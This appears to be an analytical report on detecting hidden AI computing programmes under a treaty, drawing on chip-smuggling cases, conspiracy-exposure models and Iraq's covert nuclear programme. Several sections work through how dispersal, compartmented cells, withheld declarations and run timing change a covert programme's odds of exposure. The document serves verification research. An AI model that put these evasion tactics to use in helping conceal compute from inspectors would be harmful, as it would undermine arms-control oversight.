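The black-market estimate offers a rough check because it does not use that assumption. If all 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents reached China, they would be 40% of its middle figure of 700,000. The share would be 12% at the top of its range, 2.3 million, and 100% at the bottom, 230,000. The true share is probably below 40%, since some allegations will turn out to be wrong. Other published estimates are weaker checks than they seem, because Epoch AI took part of its method from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk built its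 estimate on the same work.

New cases could still raise the share. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged a Californian company owner in October 2026 with smuggling servers worth more than $300 million. The alleged route ran through Malaysia and Singapore, according to Uko's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (2026).

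In these figures, "caught" means only that an allegation eventually became public. Epoch AI leaves out attempts known to have failed, such as the Thai order, and includes chips that had reached China long before anyone was charged. A late discovery is still useful to someone looking for a hidden AI programme, because the chips will run for years. Investigators learn that chips are missing and who bought them, but none of the four cases is publicly known to have led them to the racks where the chips ended up.

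### Few large orders or many small ones

Two large buyers, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the H100-equivalents in the alleged cases on Epoch AI's list. Seven of the 12 cases involved 2,400 chips or fewer, and together they account for about 5% of the chips. In one of them, the Houston company in Operation Gatekeeper got 1,776 chips to China, slightly more than the 101-site run would need.

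Large orders attract more checks. Epoch AI cites a $120 million order large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, but the order is still listed as a diversion. Small sales seem to lead to fewer named cases. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors of restricted chips in China, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell them, many with only dozens of chips to offer.

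The evidence doesn't establish that small orders are safer for the buyer. A dealer with 50 chips may have bought them from a network that smuggled 50,000, so a small sale inside China may come from a large purchase abroad. Investigators and reporters also put more effort into large cases. Nobody knows how many large and small purchases took place in total, including the undiscovered ones, so analysts can't compare their risks of exposure.

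A programme that buys chips only in small lots needs many orders, even if each is less likely to attract attention than a large one. Two eight-chip servers, enough for one site at the registration threshold, might look like an ordinary business purchase. Equipping 2,880 sites that way would take 2,880 purchases, either spread across many sellers who would each see a small part of the buying or made through a few who would see a pattern.

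Smuggling is also an ongoing trade, which makes it easier to catch than a single purchase. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender reveals earlier deals as well. A programme that bought all its chips at once would give investigators fewer chances to detect it, although they might need fewer chances under a treaty that tracked every new chip.

### Chips that no foreign supplier sells

All four cases depended on American technology and on sellers with a legal duty to check their customers. A state that already has chips could avoid most of this by moving some of them out of ordinary data centres before an agreement takes effect and leaving them out of its first declaration. No foreign company would have to sell or ship anything at that point, and companies' old sales records would show only that the country had once bought the chips.

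Outside estimates are too imprecise to reveal such a gap. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to China as a whole, and about 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI had traced far fewer chips, about 15% of the total, to the buildings that house them.

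China's total stock would be about 2 million H100-equivalents if Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggling is right. The largest of Rahman's programmes needs about 46,000, a little over 2% of that. The 90% range for smuggled chips alone spans 1.3 million, so nobody could spot a missing 46,000 by comparing national totals.

A state that makes its own chips could also secretly keep some of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a secret factory for the most advanced chips is not feasible today, because such plants are too large and complex. They also note that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Those suppliers would notice a state building up a chip industry, but not whether 2% of its output was being diverted. Detecting that would take inspectors inside the factory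 or an employee who notices that the figures don't match. Iraq's nuclear programme was more exposed to detection because it relied on foreign suppliers.

Once an agreement is in force, the state can no longer add to its hidden stock without risking exposure if inspectors track every new chip from the factory onwards. The chips it already has will wear out. A stock of 1,616 chips needs about 300 repairs a year, and some of those repairs will require a new chip. The programme must therefore set aside spares at the start, shrink as its hardware fails, or divert chips from production that inspectors are now counting.

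## Turning the count into a probability of exposure

To turn a count of people or sites into a probability of exposure, an analyst must assign each one a chance of revealing the programme. Nobody has measured that chance for hidden AI computing, so a figure such as 1% a year per site is only an illustration. The formulas are still useful because they show which unknowns matter and when adding more sites stops making a difference.

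### Independent sites

Suppose that every site has the same exposure rate h, and that events at one site have no bearing on the others. One site then stays secret for T years with probability exp(−hT), where exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. All N sites stay secret only if each one does, so the probabilities multiply to exp(−NhT). The chance of at least one exposure is what remains:

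P = 1 − exp(−NhT)

The product NhT is the expected number of exposures. When NhT is small, P is almost equal to it, so ten sites are nearly ten times as risky as one. When NhT is large, P is already close to 1, and adding sites raises it only slightly. The table shows this for a programme that runs for two years.

| Exposure rate per site | One site | Ten sites | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 0.2% | 2.0% | 9.9 |
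| 1% a year | 2.0% | 18% | 9.2 |
| 5% a year | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 |
| 20% a year | 33% | 98% | 3.0 |

Rahman's claim that the attack surface is proportional to the number of sites is therefore correct for the expected number of exposures, but it holds for the probability of exposure only while that probability is low.

The table also gives every site the same h, but splitting a site produces smaller ones, which are probably less noticeable. If a site's exposure rate is proportional to its size raised to the power β, then splitting it into N equal parts multiplies the total rate by N^(1−β). Splitting a site into 100 parts therefore leaves the total rate unchanged if β = 1, raises it tenfold if β = 0.5, and raises it a hundredfold if β = 0. Splitting makes a programme safer only if β is above 1, which may be true near 10 megawatts, where satellites begin to pick out data centres reliably. Far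 below that size β is probably closer to 0, because even a tiny site needs a lease, but nobody has estimated β.

### Counting people instead of sites

The same reasoning works for people. If each of S staff has a chance p per year of revealing the programme, the probability of exposure over T years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(ST)

where ST is the number of person-years. For small p this is nearly the same as 1 − exp(−pST). Putting in the footprint formula, S = F + aN + bC, splits the expected number of exposures into p(F + bC)T, which does not grow with the number of sites if the chips are fixed, and paNT, which does. With a guard post at every site, each site adds 5.2p a year. With travelling crews it adds 0.04p, or 130 times less.

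Using the same p for everyone is a simplification. A planner can reveal far more than a landlord, so a careful estimate uses a separate p for each group and adds up the results.

### Grimes's estimate

The best-known attempt to measure p comes from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. The paper, published in the journal PLOS ONE, argues that popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, would need far too many people to keep quiet. Its formula is

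L = 1 − exp(−tφ), with φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here L is the probability that the secret is out after t years, N is the number of people who know it, and φ is the yearly rate of failure. To estimate p, Grimes took three secrets that were exposed and assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out.

| Exposed secret | People involved, at most | Years to exposure | Estimated p per year |
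|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's (NSA's) internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest value, to be as generous as possible to the conspirators. Even so, a group that wants to keep its risk of exposure below 5% for ten years can have at most 1,257 members.

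These figures leave the risk of exposure for a hidden AI programme very uncertain. For a staff of 500 over two years, or 1,000 person-years, the chance of exposure is 0.4% at the lowest p and 22% at the highest. For 5,000 people over the same period, it is 4% and 91%. The highest p is 60 times the lowest, so taking p from the wrong case can cause a much larger error than miscounting the staff by half.

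### A rate that cannot exceed one

Grimes's φ is the probability that at least one person talks in a given year, so it cannot exceed one. But the formula uses φ as a rate, and a rate can exceed one, since a large and leaky group might produce five leaks a year. The formula therefore limits the probability of exposure to 63% within one year and 86% within two, even if millions of people know the secret.

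The error is large for the biggest groups. For a suppressed cancer cure known to 714,000 drug-company employees, Grimes calculates that exposure becomes 95% likely after 3.17 years. The uncapped rate Np gives about one year.

The ceiling also makes the answer depend on the unit of time. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used practically the same p but converted it to a weekly chance. A plot among 2.1 million telecoms workers then takes 20 weeks to reach a 95% chance of exposure. If time is counted in years instead, the same formula and p give three years. The uncapped formula gives 18 weeks in either unit.

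For a hidden AI programme, the ceiling matters only if each person is fairly likely to leak. With 5,000 staff, it lowers the yearly rate by 1% at Grimes's lowest value of p and by about 40% at the highest.

Within days, a commenter using the name nmrqip (2016) found a different mistake. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip pointed out that some of Grimes's curves showed the probability of exposure falling as conspirators died, which is impossible because a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced tφ with the integral of φ over time, which adds up the rate year by year as the group changes. This did not change the results for groups of constant size. The corrected form suits a programme whose workforce peaks during installation, provided the analyst keeps counting installers after they leave, since they can still talk.

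### The secrets that stayed secret

All three of Grimes's cases ended in exposure, which biases the estimate of p upwards. Suppose there were 100 secret programmes of 1,000 people each, with a true p of 10 in a million. Each would have a 1% chance of exposure per year, and about six would be exposed within six years, typically after about three. An analyst who applied Grimes's method to those six, unaware of the 94 still secret, would estimate p at about 260 in a million, which is 26 times too high.

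Robbins (2017) makes this objection in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* and adds that the headcounts are guesswork. The 30,000 figure for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff. If only 300 of them could have known, the same arithmetic makes p 100 times higher, so counting too many people biases p downward, in the opposite direction to the first bias.

Grimes concedes that using exposed cases might make p too high, but thinks the inflated headcounts lower it by more. He also mentions how quickly even small conspiracies such as Watergate came out. But Watergate is another exposed case, so it can't correct for the conspiracies that were never exposed, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

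The longest critique, Hagen's *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), questions whether the three cases belong together. The Tuskegee researchers published their findings in medical journals, whereas Edward Snowden took great personal risks to reveal PRISM. Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's objection that none of the people who revealed these secrets had taken part in them. Hagen answers that all three at least worked inside the institutions, but that the number of employees who could have found out has little to do with the size of the institution. For a hidden AI programme, N should therefore include a cleaner who might notice the servers, but not a payroll clerk who never could.

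In the discussion that nmrqip started, the journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates of p were better than none. That is fair, but the true value could still lie outside their range of 4 to 245 in a million.

### Why large firms struggle to cheat on tax

Economists derived almost the same formula for tax evasion. In *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015) consider a firm that reports false wages to the tax office and needs its employees to cooperate. Each employee has a small chance ε of revealing the true accounts, whether by mistake, over a grievance or for moral reasons. If N employees know about the false reports, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − ε)^N.

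Their model also includes the firm's decision whether to cheat. A firm that is caught pays the tax it owed plus a fine of θ times that amount, so cheating pays only if the chance of detection is below 1/(1 + θ). If the fine equals the tax, the limit is 50%. With ε at 1%, a firm of 69 employees or more would then report honestly, even if the tax office never found anything on its own. Random audits in Denmark found much less evasion in firms with more employees, which fits this pattern, although large and small firms also differ in other ways.

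A government running a secret AI programme might accept much worse odds, because it may value the result far more than it fears sanctions, which corresponds to a very small θ. It also has more power over its employees than a firm does. In the model, if all employees could bind themselves never to talk, ε would be zero and the size of the firm would make no difference. Planners who expect leaks will also avoid large programmes, so existing large programmes probably have more reliable staff than average.

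Kleven and colleagues also consider the case where employees know only about their own false wages. The firm then falsifies the wages of only a few highly paid people, because this saves the most tax per employee who knows. They compare this with corporate tax shelters, which only a few key accountants understand. In both versions of the model, one informant is enough to bring down the whole scheme, because the firm has to keep accurate records and investigators can demand them. A technician who reports one hidden computing site may give investigators much less evidence.

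### Events that expose every site at once

The defection of a senior planner would expose a programme of one site as surely as a programme of a hundred. If such common causes have a combined rate g, the formula becomes

P = 1 − exp(−(g + Nh)T)

Suppose g is 5% a year and h is 0.1%. Over two years, the probability of exposure is 9.7% with one site, 11% with ten and 26% with 100. Going from one site to ten adds little risk because most of the risk still comes from the planners. The sites together contribute as much risk as the common causes only when N reaches g/h, which is 50 here.

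Some shared causes affect only part of the programme, such as an electricity company's review of unusual customers or the arrest of a technician who serves 25 sites. These causes make discoveries cluster, so for the same average number of sites found, investigators are more likely to find none and also more likely to find many.

### What one discovered site leads to

So far each discovery has counted as exposure of the programme. If a discovered site leads investigators to the rest only with linkage probability q, the formula for independent sites becomes

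P = 1 − exp(−NhqT)

If a programme runs 100 sites for two years and h is 1% a year, investigators can expect to find two of them. The programme's chance of exposure is then 86% if q is 1 and 18% if q is 0.1. A programme of ten sites with a q of 1 would have the same 18% risk over those two years.

A constant q is probably too simple, because a second discovery can change how investigators interpret the first. One undeclared room of servers might belong to a careless business, while two identical rooms in different towns suggest a plan. If investigators need two discoveries to recognise the programme, the risk at first grows roughly with the square of the number of sites. With h at 0.1% a year, the probability of two discoveries within two years is about 0.02% for ten sites and 1.8% for 100. Ten times as many sites therefore bring almost 90 times the risk, so Rahman's proportionality understates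 the danger to the evader in this case.

### Losing sites without losing the programme

Each site has a probability of 1 − exp(−hT) of being discovered, however many others there are, so the expected share of sites found does not depend on N. If h is 1% a year and T is two years, that share is about 2%.

Splitting a programme across sites changes the spread around that average. A programme with one site has a 2% chance of losing everything and otherwise loses nothing. A programme with 100 independent sites has an 86% chance of losing at least one, but the chance of losing more than ten is about one in 100,000. Dispersal can therefore protect a programme's capacity while making it very likely that at least one site is discovered, which suits a planner who fears bombing much better than one who needs secrecy.

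This protection disappears if discovering one site leads to the others. With 100 sites and a q of 0.5, the programme has a 63% chance of losing everything, compared with 2% for a single site. If every site has the same h, splitting reduces the chance of total loss only when q is below 1/N, or 1% for 100 sites. This comparison somewhat understates the benefit of splitting, since a single site with 100 times as many chips as each small site would probably be easier to notice.

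### Who should know whom

Compartmentation reduces q, but it also has drawbacks, which *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) analyses for criminal organisations. Sharing information widely builds trust and makes the group work better, but it also lets the police learn more from anyone they catch. The best arrangement can be a hierarchy or separate cells, depending on circumstances that include the authorities' methods of detection.

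Dividing sites among more cells can limit the damage from each leak without reducing the expected loss. Suppose that 100 sites are divided equally among two-person crews, and that each technician has a 1% chance per year of revealing every address they know. With four crews, eight technicians know 25 addresses each. The chance that at least one of them talks is 8% a year, and investigators would then typically learn of a quarter of the sites. With 20 crews, 40 technicians know five addresses each. The chance of a leak rises to 33% a year, but a typical leak reveals only five sites. In both cases, the expected loss is about two sites a year.

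Cells therefore replace rare large losses with frequent small ones. That helps the programme if investigators cannot make sense of five addresses, but if five identical rooms are enough to reveal the programme, more cells make exposure more likely. The planners also remain a weak point, because somebody has to pay the rent on all 100 sites.

### When the rate itself is uncertain

When h or p is uncertain, putting its average value into the formula overstates the probability of exposure, because the curve flattens as the probability approaches 100%. A rate well above the average therefore raises the probability by less than a rate equally far below the average lowers it.

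Suppose that Grimes's lowest and highest values of p are equally likely, and that a programme has 5,000 staff for two years. The probability of exposure is 4% at the lowest p and 91% at the highest, an average of 48%. Putting the average p into the formula instead gives 71%. The gap between these two results is small for small programmes and grows with the number of people or sites, until exposure becomes nearly certain at any plausible p.

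If this programme stays secret for its first two years, it probably has discreet staff, and the chance that p has the high value falls from 50% to 8%. Its risk of exposure in the following two years is then only 11%. A programme that has lasted a long time is therefore likely to be harder to expose than a new one of the same size, even if its organisation has not changed.

### Many sites briefly or fewer for longer

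A training run needs a certain amount of computation, which an evader can spread over more sites or more time. If 100 sites take two years, 400 equally efficient sites take six months. Both plans use 200 site-years, so NhT is the same and the ordinary risks of running the sites don't favor either plan.

The difference comes from risks that grow with only one of the two. Common causes grow with time, so the fast plan reduces them to a quarter. The risks of setting up a site, such as a suspicious electrician or a misdirected delivery, arise once per site, so the fast plan multiplies them by four. Suppose that running a site carries a risk of 0.1% a year, setting one up carries another 0.1%, and common causes add 5% a year. The slow plan then has a 33% chance of exposure and the fast one 46%. If common causes add 50% a year instead, the figures are 73% for the slow plan and 57% for the fast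 one. An analyst who expects planners to fear defectors should therefore look for larger, quicker programmes. (In practice, 400 sites would need more than six months, because efficiency falls as sites are added.)

Rahman discusses the same trade-off without attaching probabilities to it, and expects some evaders, including those training the most capable models, to keep their runs going for as long as is worthwhile. The limit is about two years, because a longer run would be overtaken by one that started later with better chips and methods. At today's pace of progress the limit would be about four and a half months, but Rahman assumes that a treaty slows progress to 6% a year in chips and 50% a year in software, which extends the limit to 740 days.

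The value of T also depends on what exposure is meant to prevent. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady, who points out that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their aim. A worker who talks three years after a two-year training run may help to punish the people responsible, but it is too late to stop them from training the model.

### The AI Futures Project's estimate

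The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a much larger hidden programme in *AI 2040*, a scenario it published in July 2026 to recommend how governments should handle AI. In it, the United States and China agree to put their chips in data centres that both can inspect. A supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. The estimate assumes that China hides the chips competently and that the United States carries out the plan competently.

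The estimate is of how large a programme could be without producing unambiguous evidence of a violation, not of how likely a programme of a given size is to be exposed. Exposure requires much less than unambiguous evidence. The United States might be fairly sure that a programme existed and still not have such evidence. So the range does not show that a project within it would probably remain secret.

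The amounts of computing power are also far larger than in Rahman's scenarios. The AI Futures Project's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Rahman's 2,880-site programme uses about 46,000, or 16 per site. At that size, even the low end of the range would need 12,500 sites, so a project like this would surely use bigger ones. The AI Futures Project's middle estimate for the hidden project was 1.5 million before any allowance for later detection, and one branch of its scenario assumes about 500,000.

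*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the two governments would look for existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and chip makers' sales records would be used to find the others. The project expects this to locate 98.5% of all chips. That is ambitious, given that Epoch AI could trace only 15% to particular buildings from public information. However, governments could demand records that Epoch AI never saw.

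The hidden 1.5% would need more than ten years to produce an AI powerful enough to give China a decisive advantage, according to *Introducing Plan A*. If common causes alone add 5% a year, the chance of exposure is about 10% over two years and 39% over ten.

The project's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. They list this among the subjects where more research could easily improve their estimates. They expect to be confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, largely because they hope for reliable lie detectors and ways to audit AI systems without revealing private data. A working lie detector would change p more than any other measure considered here, since inspectors could learn the secret from people who did not intend to reveal it.

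## Iraq's nuclear programme after the Osirak strike

Nobody has measured exposure rates for hidden AI computing, so analysts have to learn from other secret programmes that investigators later examined in detail. Iraq's attempt to build a nuclear bomb in the 1980s is among the best documented. Thousands of people worked on it at about nine main sites, and its main method of making bomb material stayed secret from 1982 until mid-1991. Outsiders learned most of what they know about the programme after the Gulf War of early 1991, when a defeated Iraq had to let in United Nations inspectors.

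The fullest official account is the *Fourth consolidated report of the Director General* (1997) from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Much of the report rests on statements by Iraqi officials, which inspectors compared with documents and equipment. Those officials were unreliable. *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, the Federation of American Scientists' digest of the inspection reports, notes that in the early inspections Iraq persistently admitted activities only after inspectors had exposed them.

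### Before the strike

In 1981 most of Iraq's nuclear work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad with one Soviet reactor and two French ones. The larger French reactor, Tammuz-1, is usually called Osirak outside Iraq. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so IAEA inspectors regularly counted its declared nuclear material. Israel nevertheless feared that Osirak would produce plutonium for a bomb. It first tried to delay the project through diplomatic pressure, according to *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, a 2004 thesis. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor.

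Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) drew on new Iraqi sources and concluded that Iraq had no covert weapons programme before the strike. According to a summary in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, the study found that the nuclear programme was drifting, political support for a weapons option was inconsistent at best, and the reactor was badly suited to weapons work. If Iraq had already been working on a bomb, the strike would explain less of the secrecy that followed.

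Some of Iraq's purchases before the strike look more like keeping an option open than like a weapons programme already under way. Iraq received 138 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Portugal in June 1980 and 137 tonnes from Niger in February 1981. These deliveries could suggest a weapons programme, because Osirak ran on highly enriched uranium and could not use concentrate as fuel. But Iraq told the IAEA about both in August 1981 and never used the material.

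### Ten years of enrichment

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a bomb needs, and enrichment raises that share. At the end of 1981, Iraq chose electromagnetic separation as its main enrichment method. A separator turns uranium into a beam of charged atoms and bends the beam with a large magnet. The lighter uranium-235 atoms follow a tighter curve, so they can be collected separately. The United States had used this method in the 1940s and then dropped it because it was slow and used a lot of electricity. According to the IAEA, Iraq's planners decided against centrifuges and lasers because these were more complex and needed equipment under export control.

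The managers of the electromagnetic and weapons work, later named Petrochemical Project 3 or PC-3, told inspectors that they had avoided foreign help because they thought the risk of discovery, for instance through infiltration, far outweighed the technical benefits. But a foreign construction company put up many of the main buildings at Tarmiya, the first full-scale plant. Iraq says that no foreign company worked on Ash Sharqat, Tarmiya's twin.

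Progress was slow. Small experimental separators were running at Tuwaitha by early 1985, but engineers did not begin installing production machines at Tarmiya until early 1990. When the Gulf War began, eight of the 90 planned machines were partly working. They had produced 685 grams of uranium enriched to about 3%, while the plan called for 15 kilograms a year at 93%. The IAEA thought Tarmiya would have needed extraordinary luck to make 15 kilograms before 1994. By that estimate, Iraq was still several years from its goal after keeping the programme secret for nine years.

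A second group accepted foreign help. It had been studying gas diffusion, another enrichment method, but switched in August 1987 to centrifuges, which spin uranium gas fast enough to separate heavier atoms from lighter ones. In 1988 it turned to H & H, a German company that already supplied machine tools to Iraq's arms industry. H & H introduced the group to three former employees of MAN, a German company that had helped develop centrifuges for the European enrichment company Urenco. The three provided detailed drawings and about 170 technical reports, and one of them supplied about 50 carbon-fibre rotors. By mid-1990, a prototype was separating uranium. The IAEA concluded that outside help had greatly sped up this work.

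### Staff and money

There are few reliable figures for the size of the programme. The IAEA describes it as very well funded but gives no total. Press estimates run as high as $10 billion, but no published accounts confirm them. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that after the strike Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha. In 1993 the CIA told Congress that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians, of whom perhaps a few hundred were essential.

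These figures suggest a rise from roughly 700 people to 7,000, though they don't cover quite the same group and neither comes from a payroll. The total workforce was larger still, because counts of scientists and technicians leave out builders, guards and drivers.

Rough numbers are enough to check Grimes's leak rates. If the staff averaged 3,000 over nine years, the total was 27,000 person-years. At Grimes's highest rate, about seven people would have given the programme away. At his lowest, there was about a 10% chance that anyone would. As far as the public knows, Iraq's record fits the low end better, though a spy's report to a foreign government would not have appeared in the newspapers.

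### Nine sites and the reasons for them

The IAEA's report describes what each site did. Its reasons for standing apart are partly a judgement, because Iraq's own explanations are incomplete.

| Site | Function | Likely reason for a separate site |
|---|---|---|
| Tuwaitha | Research, experimental separators and, until 1990, weapon design | The original, declared centre |
| Tarmiya | First full-scale electromagnetic plant | Technical: an industrial plant |
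| Ash Sharqat | Second plant, with the same planned equipment as Tarmiya | Duplicate, for insurance, extra capacity or both |
| Rashdiya | Centrifuge development from 1987 | Secrecy and a separate management |
| Al Furat | Centrifuge factory and test hall, unfinished | Technical: mass production in clean rooms |
| Al Atheer | Weapon design, uranium casting and explosives tests | Technical, with a cover story as a materials centre |
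| Al Qa Qaa | Shaped explosives for the weapon | Technical: an existing explosives works |
| Al Jesira | Uranium compounds for the separators | Technical: a large chemical plant |
| Al Qaim | Extracting uranium from phosphate | Technical: next to a fertiliser plant |

Most of these sites existed because each stage of making a bomb needs a different kind of plant. Rashdiya is the clearest case of a site chosen to escape notice, since the centrifuge group moved into a former irrigation research centre in a Baghdad suburb. Ash Sharqat, the only full duplicate, would have raised planned output from 15 to 30 kilograms a year, so it may have been meant as more than a backup.

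### Did the strike scatter the programme?

Iraq probably spread its nuclear work over many sites because the work outgrew its laboratories and needed factories. A common account treats the move as a response to Israel's bombing of the reactor, but the dates do not fit this well. For six years after the strike, both enrichment teams did most of their research at Tuwaitha, the site Israel had bombed. The centrifuge group left in August 1987. Engineers completed the designs for Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat the same year, and most of the weapon designers moved to Al Atheer in May 1990. Planners who mainly feared another air raid are unlikely to have waited so long.

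The strike more plausibly caused the secrecy. Braut-Hegghammer argues that it triggered a covert weapons programme but forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, and that a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. Iraq chose its enrichment strategy within months of losing the reactor, which supports the claim that the strike triggered the programme. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns more generally that such attacks can push a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

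Defenders of the strike can reply that it delayed Iraq's progress towards a bomb. Critics answer that Osirak was poorly equipped to make plutonium, and that its foreign suppliers would probably have stopped delivering fuel if Iraq had tried. Iraq's later conduct gives some support to both sides. The IAEA found that Iraq hoped for years that France would rebuild the reactor. Iraq then gave up that hope and, late in 1984, approved a plan to build its own reactor of about 40 megawatts, with facilities for making plutonium metal. By then Iraq plainly saw a reactor as a source of bomb material, but this is little evidence of what it intended before June 1981.

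Fear of bombing may still explain the twin plant at Ash Sharqat, though Iraq could have feared Iran rather than Israel. Iraq and Iran were at war until 1988, and Iranian aircraft had attacked Osirak in September 1980. The Israeli strike probably explains why Iraq chose a hidden enrichment programme, while industrial needs probably explain most of the programme's sites. Iraq is therefore a poor example of a state multiplying sites to avoid detection.

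### What outsiders knew before the war

IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha throughout the 1980s, but their job was to check declared material, and they had little right to enter other buildings. Iraq ran its experimental separators in two of those buildings from 1985. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its engineers began fitting out a chemical plant at Tuwaitha to extract highly enriched uranium from research reactor fuel and make a bomb. On 19 and 20 November, while that work continued elsewhere on the site, inspectors verified all the fuel. Their count was correct because the extraction had not yet begun. The engineers were testing the plant by December.

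Uranium purchases gave little warning either. In 1981 and 1982, Iraq bought about 24 tonnes of uranium dioxide from Brazil without telling the IAEA. Brazil had no duty to report the sale. The IAEA learned of it only from an Iraqi declaration in July 1991, and did not confirm the quantities with the Brazilian government until July 1994. Iraq also failed to report a second delivery from Niger, of 139 tonnes. Inspectors were unaware of both purchases for nine years, even though Iraq was under regular inspection.

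Centrifuge purchases in Europe were riskier for Iraq. German customs officers at Frankfurt airport seized machine tools and maraging steel parts that a Swiss manufacturer was supplying. Maraging steel is a very strong alloy used in centrifuge rotors. Iraq approached other suppliers in Germany, Switzerland and Yugoslavia, and a British and a German company each put up a large building at Al Furat. Iraq also bought 100 tonnes of maraging steel, far more than it needed at the time. Each deal created invoices and witnesses in places where Iraq's police had no power.

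Foreign governments had some warning of the centrifuge work, but apparently little or none of the electromagnetic programme, which was Iraq's main method of enriching uranium. When the bombing began in January 1991, the American target list included only two nuclear sites, according to the US Air Force's later survey of the air war. Inspectors eventually found more than 20, counting supporting facilities.

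This partly supports the PC-3 managers' view of foreign help. The route that used many foreign suppliers left traces abroad, while the one that used few stayed hidden until the war. But the seizure at Frankfurt did not lead anyone to Rashdiya, where the centrifuge team worked. Much as in the chip-smuggling cases, investigators learned what a buyer wanted but not where the goods would end up.

### How the programme came to light

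The table lists the main discoveries in order. Its last column gives the best-known source of each, although governments do not always reveal what prompted an inspection.

| Date | What came out | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1991 | Electromagnetic enrichment | Person: a defecting engineer |
| June 1991 | Hidden separator equipment near Fallujah | Inspection and photographs |
| July 1991 | Al Furat | Inspection |
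| September 1991 | The true purpose of Al Atheer | Inspection: seized documents |
| 1993 | Foreign suppliers of the centrifuge work | Purchases: another government's information, then Iraqi admissions |
| 1994 | Laser enrichment research | Another government's information, original source unknown |
| August 1995 | The plan to use reactor fuel, and the role of Rashdiya | Person: Hussein Kamel |

Bombing had done a lot of damage but revealed little about the programme. It does not seem to have destroyed any main building at Rashdiya or Al Furat, and most of the important buildings at Al Atheer stood until inspectors blew them up in 1992. Bombing also destroyed evidence, and Iraqi demolition crews removed more. An IAEA Bulletin account of the first inspection, in May 1991, describes direct hits on every important building at Tuwaitha and the difficulty of tracing a secret programme when no equipment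 was left. The 34 inspectors also went to Tarmiya but did not establish what it was for.

The explanation came from an Iraqi engineer who defected that spring and told American officials about the electromagnetic programme. The IAEA's chronology of events omits this defection, although it lists a much more famous one in 1995. A count based only on official inspection records would therefore understate what human intelligence contributed.

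At the end of June, inspectors asked to enter military camps at Abu Ghraib and Fallujah, where Iraq was hiding separator equipment. Guards at Fallujah kept them at the front gate while a convoy left by the back. The inspectors photographed the lorries, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. The photographs appeared to show undeclared enrichment equipment, and the UN sent a high-level mission to Baghdad. On 7 July Iraq admitted to several enrichment programmes. In April it had declared only Tuwaitha and Al Qaim, leaving out the other seven sites in the list above.

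The admission was incomplete, so inspectors looked for ways to test it. A United Nations report on the fourth inspection, that August, describes visits to the workshops that had made parts for the separators. The workshops' capacity matched the number of parts Iraq had declared, which made a large hidden stock less likely. Iraq said that the Al Furat factory, which inspectors learned of during the same inspection, would make 200 centrifuges a year, but the IAEA thought it could have made perhaps 5,000.

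In September, inspectors found a large store of documents in Baghdad. Iraqi forces seized most of the papers, removed those on weapon design and returned the rest about six hours later, then held the inspectors in a car park for four days. But the team had kept a progress report that proved Al Atheer's purpose. By the end of the next inspection, in October, Iraq had admitted to weapons work and the team had an organisation chart, according to the United Nations' *Rapport sur la septième inspection effectuée en Iraq*.

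The store contained nothing on centrifuges. Iraq later explained that the centrifuge group had its own management, budget and files. Whether or not Iraq intended this, the separation meant that the biggest find of the year exposed one half of the programme and almost nothing of the other.

A visit to a covert site may reveal little. Inspectors went to Rashdiya in the summer of 1991, after Iraqi staff had removed the equipment and cleaned the site, and saw no sign of nuclear work. They returned in February 1992, according to a United Nations report on the tenth inspection. Iraq denied Rashdiya's role in the nuclear programme until 1993 and played it down for two more years. Inspectors also spent time on false leads, including a reported underground reactor that they searched for in 1992 and 1993 and did not find.

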